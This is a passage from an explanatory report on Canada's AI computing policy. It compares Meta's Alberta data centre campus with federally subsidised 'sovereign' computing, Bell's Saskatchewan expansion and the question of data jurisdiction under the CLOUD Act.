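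That gap gives Canadian providers a large price advantage. On a C$1 million bill, a start-up would pay C$200,000 to a Canadian provider and C$500,000 to an American company's subsidiary. The American provider would have to charge less than 40% of the Canadian price to be cheaper for the start-up. The fund is still small next to Meta's spending. At the 80% rate, C$1 billion supports C$1.25 billion of computing bills, about a tenth of what Meta plans to spend in Sturgeon County, excluding chips.

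The federal budget of 5 November 2026 went further and promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of sovereign computing. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) describes this as financial backing for domestic capacity. The government has not settled the details, but it mentioned two tools, offtake agreements (promises to buy a project's output before the project is built) and backstops (guarantees to cover the shortfall if someone else fails to pay).

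Both tools address start-ups' poor credit. A data centre developer borrows against its tenants' promises to pay, so it prefers an established foreign company to a young Canadian one. Demand is also high enough that developers can choose their tenants. Ali Asaria, who runs the start-up Transformer Lab, told Nichols, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price". Ottawa would probably gather a group of start-ups and guarantee their combined purchases, so that a lender could treat them as one reliable customer. Meta's contract with Greenlight gives the plant's lenders the same assurance, but Meta's credit is good enough on its own.

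The 500 MW target exceeds the Boston Consulting Group's estimate of the total AI capacity now available in Canada, but it is only half the size of Meta's first gigawatt. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 strategy, thought 500 MW might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The guarantees could cost taxpayers very little if start-ups want the computing, but Ottawa would owe money for computing that nobody needs if demand collapses.

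Federal support has gone to several sites. Ottawa helped fund Cohere's use of the Cambridge data centre, which an American company runs. In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) said it was advancing a project with Telus to build sovereign AI infrastructure, and that it would explore ways to get large commercial AI data centres built. Alberta's most natural candidate for the 500 MW is Keephills, which has a grid contract, two large Canadian investors and no tenant. Nothing public suggests that its partners have asked to be considered.

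### How Ottawa has dealt with Meta

Ottawa has made Meta's project easier without paying for it directly. It suspended its clean electricity rules in Alberta and decided that Greenlight needed no full federal assessment. Its export credit agency also reportedly lent money to the plant. But Meta's campus does not fit the government's definition of sovereign computing, and the new subsidies would not help it much. If Meta's Canadian subsidiary rented out computing, its customers could get the 50% rate at best.

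On 3 September, the federal government published principles for data centres, its most relevant step since the July announcement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) presents them as protection for electricity customers and water supplies. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Meta, Bell, Google and Anthropic were among the 23 companies and organizations that signed. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was keen to attract more data centre investment.

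One principle is that a data centre should not shift the electricity costs it causes onto Canadians. Meta says it will pay the full cost of its own power, which complies if the principle covers only that direct cost. But its demand could also raise the pool price, and with it other customers' costs, and the published summary does not make clear whether the principle covers that increase. Blakes notes that the principles create no new approvals or requirements, so a company that broke them would face reputational damage at most.

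Ottawa has been warmer towards Bell. Carney called the Saskatchewan expansion a win for Canada, and the government welcomed it as "sovereign AI infrastructure". According to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026), Solomon told a Montreal conference two days later that Canada must keep more control of its infrastructure, computing capacity and data. Ottawa apparently wants both foreign investment and domestic control, which is possible as long as foreign and domestic projects aren't competing for the same electricity.

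### The sovereignty dispute

Canadian-owned developers in Alberta are competing with Meta for grid power. Meta holds 81% of the firm grid capacity that the AESO released for large loads, so a Canadian-owned developer arriving now has to build its own power plant. Advocates of domestic ownership argue that this is a poor use of the capacity, because a campus owned and used by an American company adds almost nothing to the computing that Canadians control. The Government of Alberta argues that the project shows a gigawatt campus can be built in the province, at a private company's expense, and so gives Canadian companies "a roadmap to follow".

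In this dispute, who can use the computers matters more than where they are. Meta is building the campus for its own services, and it appears to have announced no arrangement for Canadian companies, universities or governments to use the chips. Canadians will be able to use Meta's AI products, but they could do that if the servers were in another country. The first gigawatt would more than quadruple the AI capacity located in Canada, based on the Boston Consulting Group's figure of 300 MW, but the amount that Canadian start-ups can rent would stay about the same. The critics are right on this point, at least until Meta offers access.

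Canadian ownership of the building does not solve the problem either. Saskatchewan Premier Scott Moe said Bell's expansion would keep Canadian data "stored by a Canadian company and protected under Canadian rules". In the first phase, Bell owns the buildings, but Cerebras and CoreWeave own the machines that will hold the data. The two companies' customers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Bell's advantage over Meta is that its tenants rent out computing, so a Canadian company can at least try to buy some. Bell has also said it could resell some of Cerebras's computing power to governments and businesses.

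Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, sets out a more careful test, which comes from the federal department that runs the government's own computer systems. It divides sovereignty into three parts:

- technological: the freedom to choose technology without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers
- operational: whether foreigners can interfere with how a service runs
- data: whether information stays under the country's jurisdiction and control

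Meta's campus does badly on all these measures of Canadian control. It will presumably run on foreign chips, an American company will operate it, and American courts can order Meta to hand over data. Canadian law will also apply to the site, so Canada will have some, but not exclusive, authority over what happens there.

Geist's main point is that a provider could meet Ottawa's new definition and still fail the data test. The fund requires a provider to be incorporated in Canada, to have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and to keep its computers and data in the country. But the CLOUD Act, the American law on access to data held by companies, applies if a company has enough links to the United States and controls the records, regardless of who owns it. A Canadian company with American operations could therefore receive the same kind of order as Meta. The federal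 government concedes in one framework that a Canadian supplier "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts".

This weakens the legal argument for preferring Canadian owners but not the economic one. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, told McIntyre that Ottawa's definition was "the clearest" she had seen. Her institute wants similar criteria in federal contracts so that public money does not end up with foreign firms. That argument is stronger against the Cambridge data centre than against Meta's campus, which takes little public money.

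Alberta's claim about suppliers and skills is the more plausible half of its case. PCL, Clark Builders and Stantec will learn how to build a liquid-cooled gigawatt campus, and a Canadian developer could hire them afterwards. There is some evidence from Saskatchewan that a large project changes what local suppliers can do. A Bell executive says that Prairie Steel, a manufacturer in the village of Clavet, has invested C$20 million in new equipment to supply the Regina site. The report comes from a news organization that Bell's parent company owns, but the claim is specific enough to check. A foreign customer such as Meta could have the same effect on local suppliers.

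The claim about power plants is weaker. Greenlight's contract dedicates all 932 MW of the first phase to Meta, and the grid contract can't move to another site, so neither the power nor the grid contract will be available to a domestic project for many years. A Canadian company could sign up for Greenlight's second phase, which already has its permit and which Pembina would probably find easier to finance and build after the first. Meta might also want that power for its own expansion.

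The larger weakness is that most Canadian companies can't follow the same route. Meta is paying for its own campus and did not need a tenant. It also received firm grid power on terms that no later applicant can get. Canadian start-ups lack credit, while the Keephills partners have plenty of capital but no customer. Knowing that a gigawatt campus can be built solves neither problem. Ottawa's purchase guarantees would do more for domestic projects, which could then make use of Meta's contractors.

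Alberta could also have asked Meta for a share of the campus's computing capacity, an idea from the province's 2025 levy consultation. Five percent of a 1 GW campus would be 50 MW, a tenth of the new federal target. Meta might have refused, or wanted a lower levy in return. The province will have another chance to ask if Meta requests more grid power to expand, because the new rules would apply to that request.
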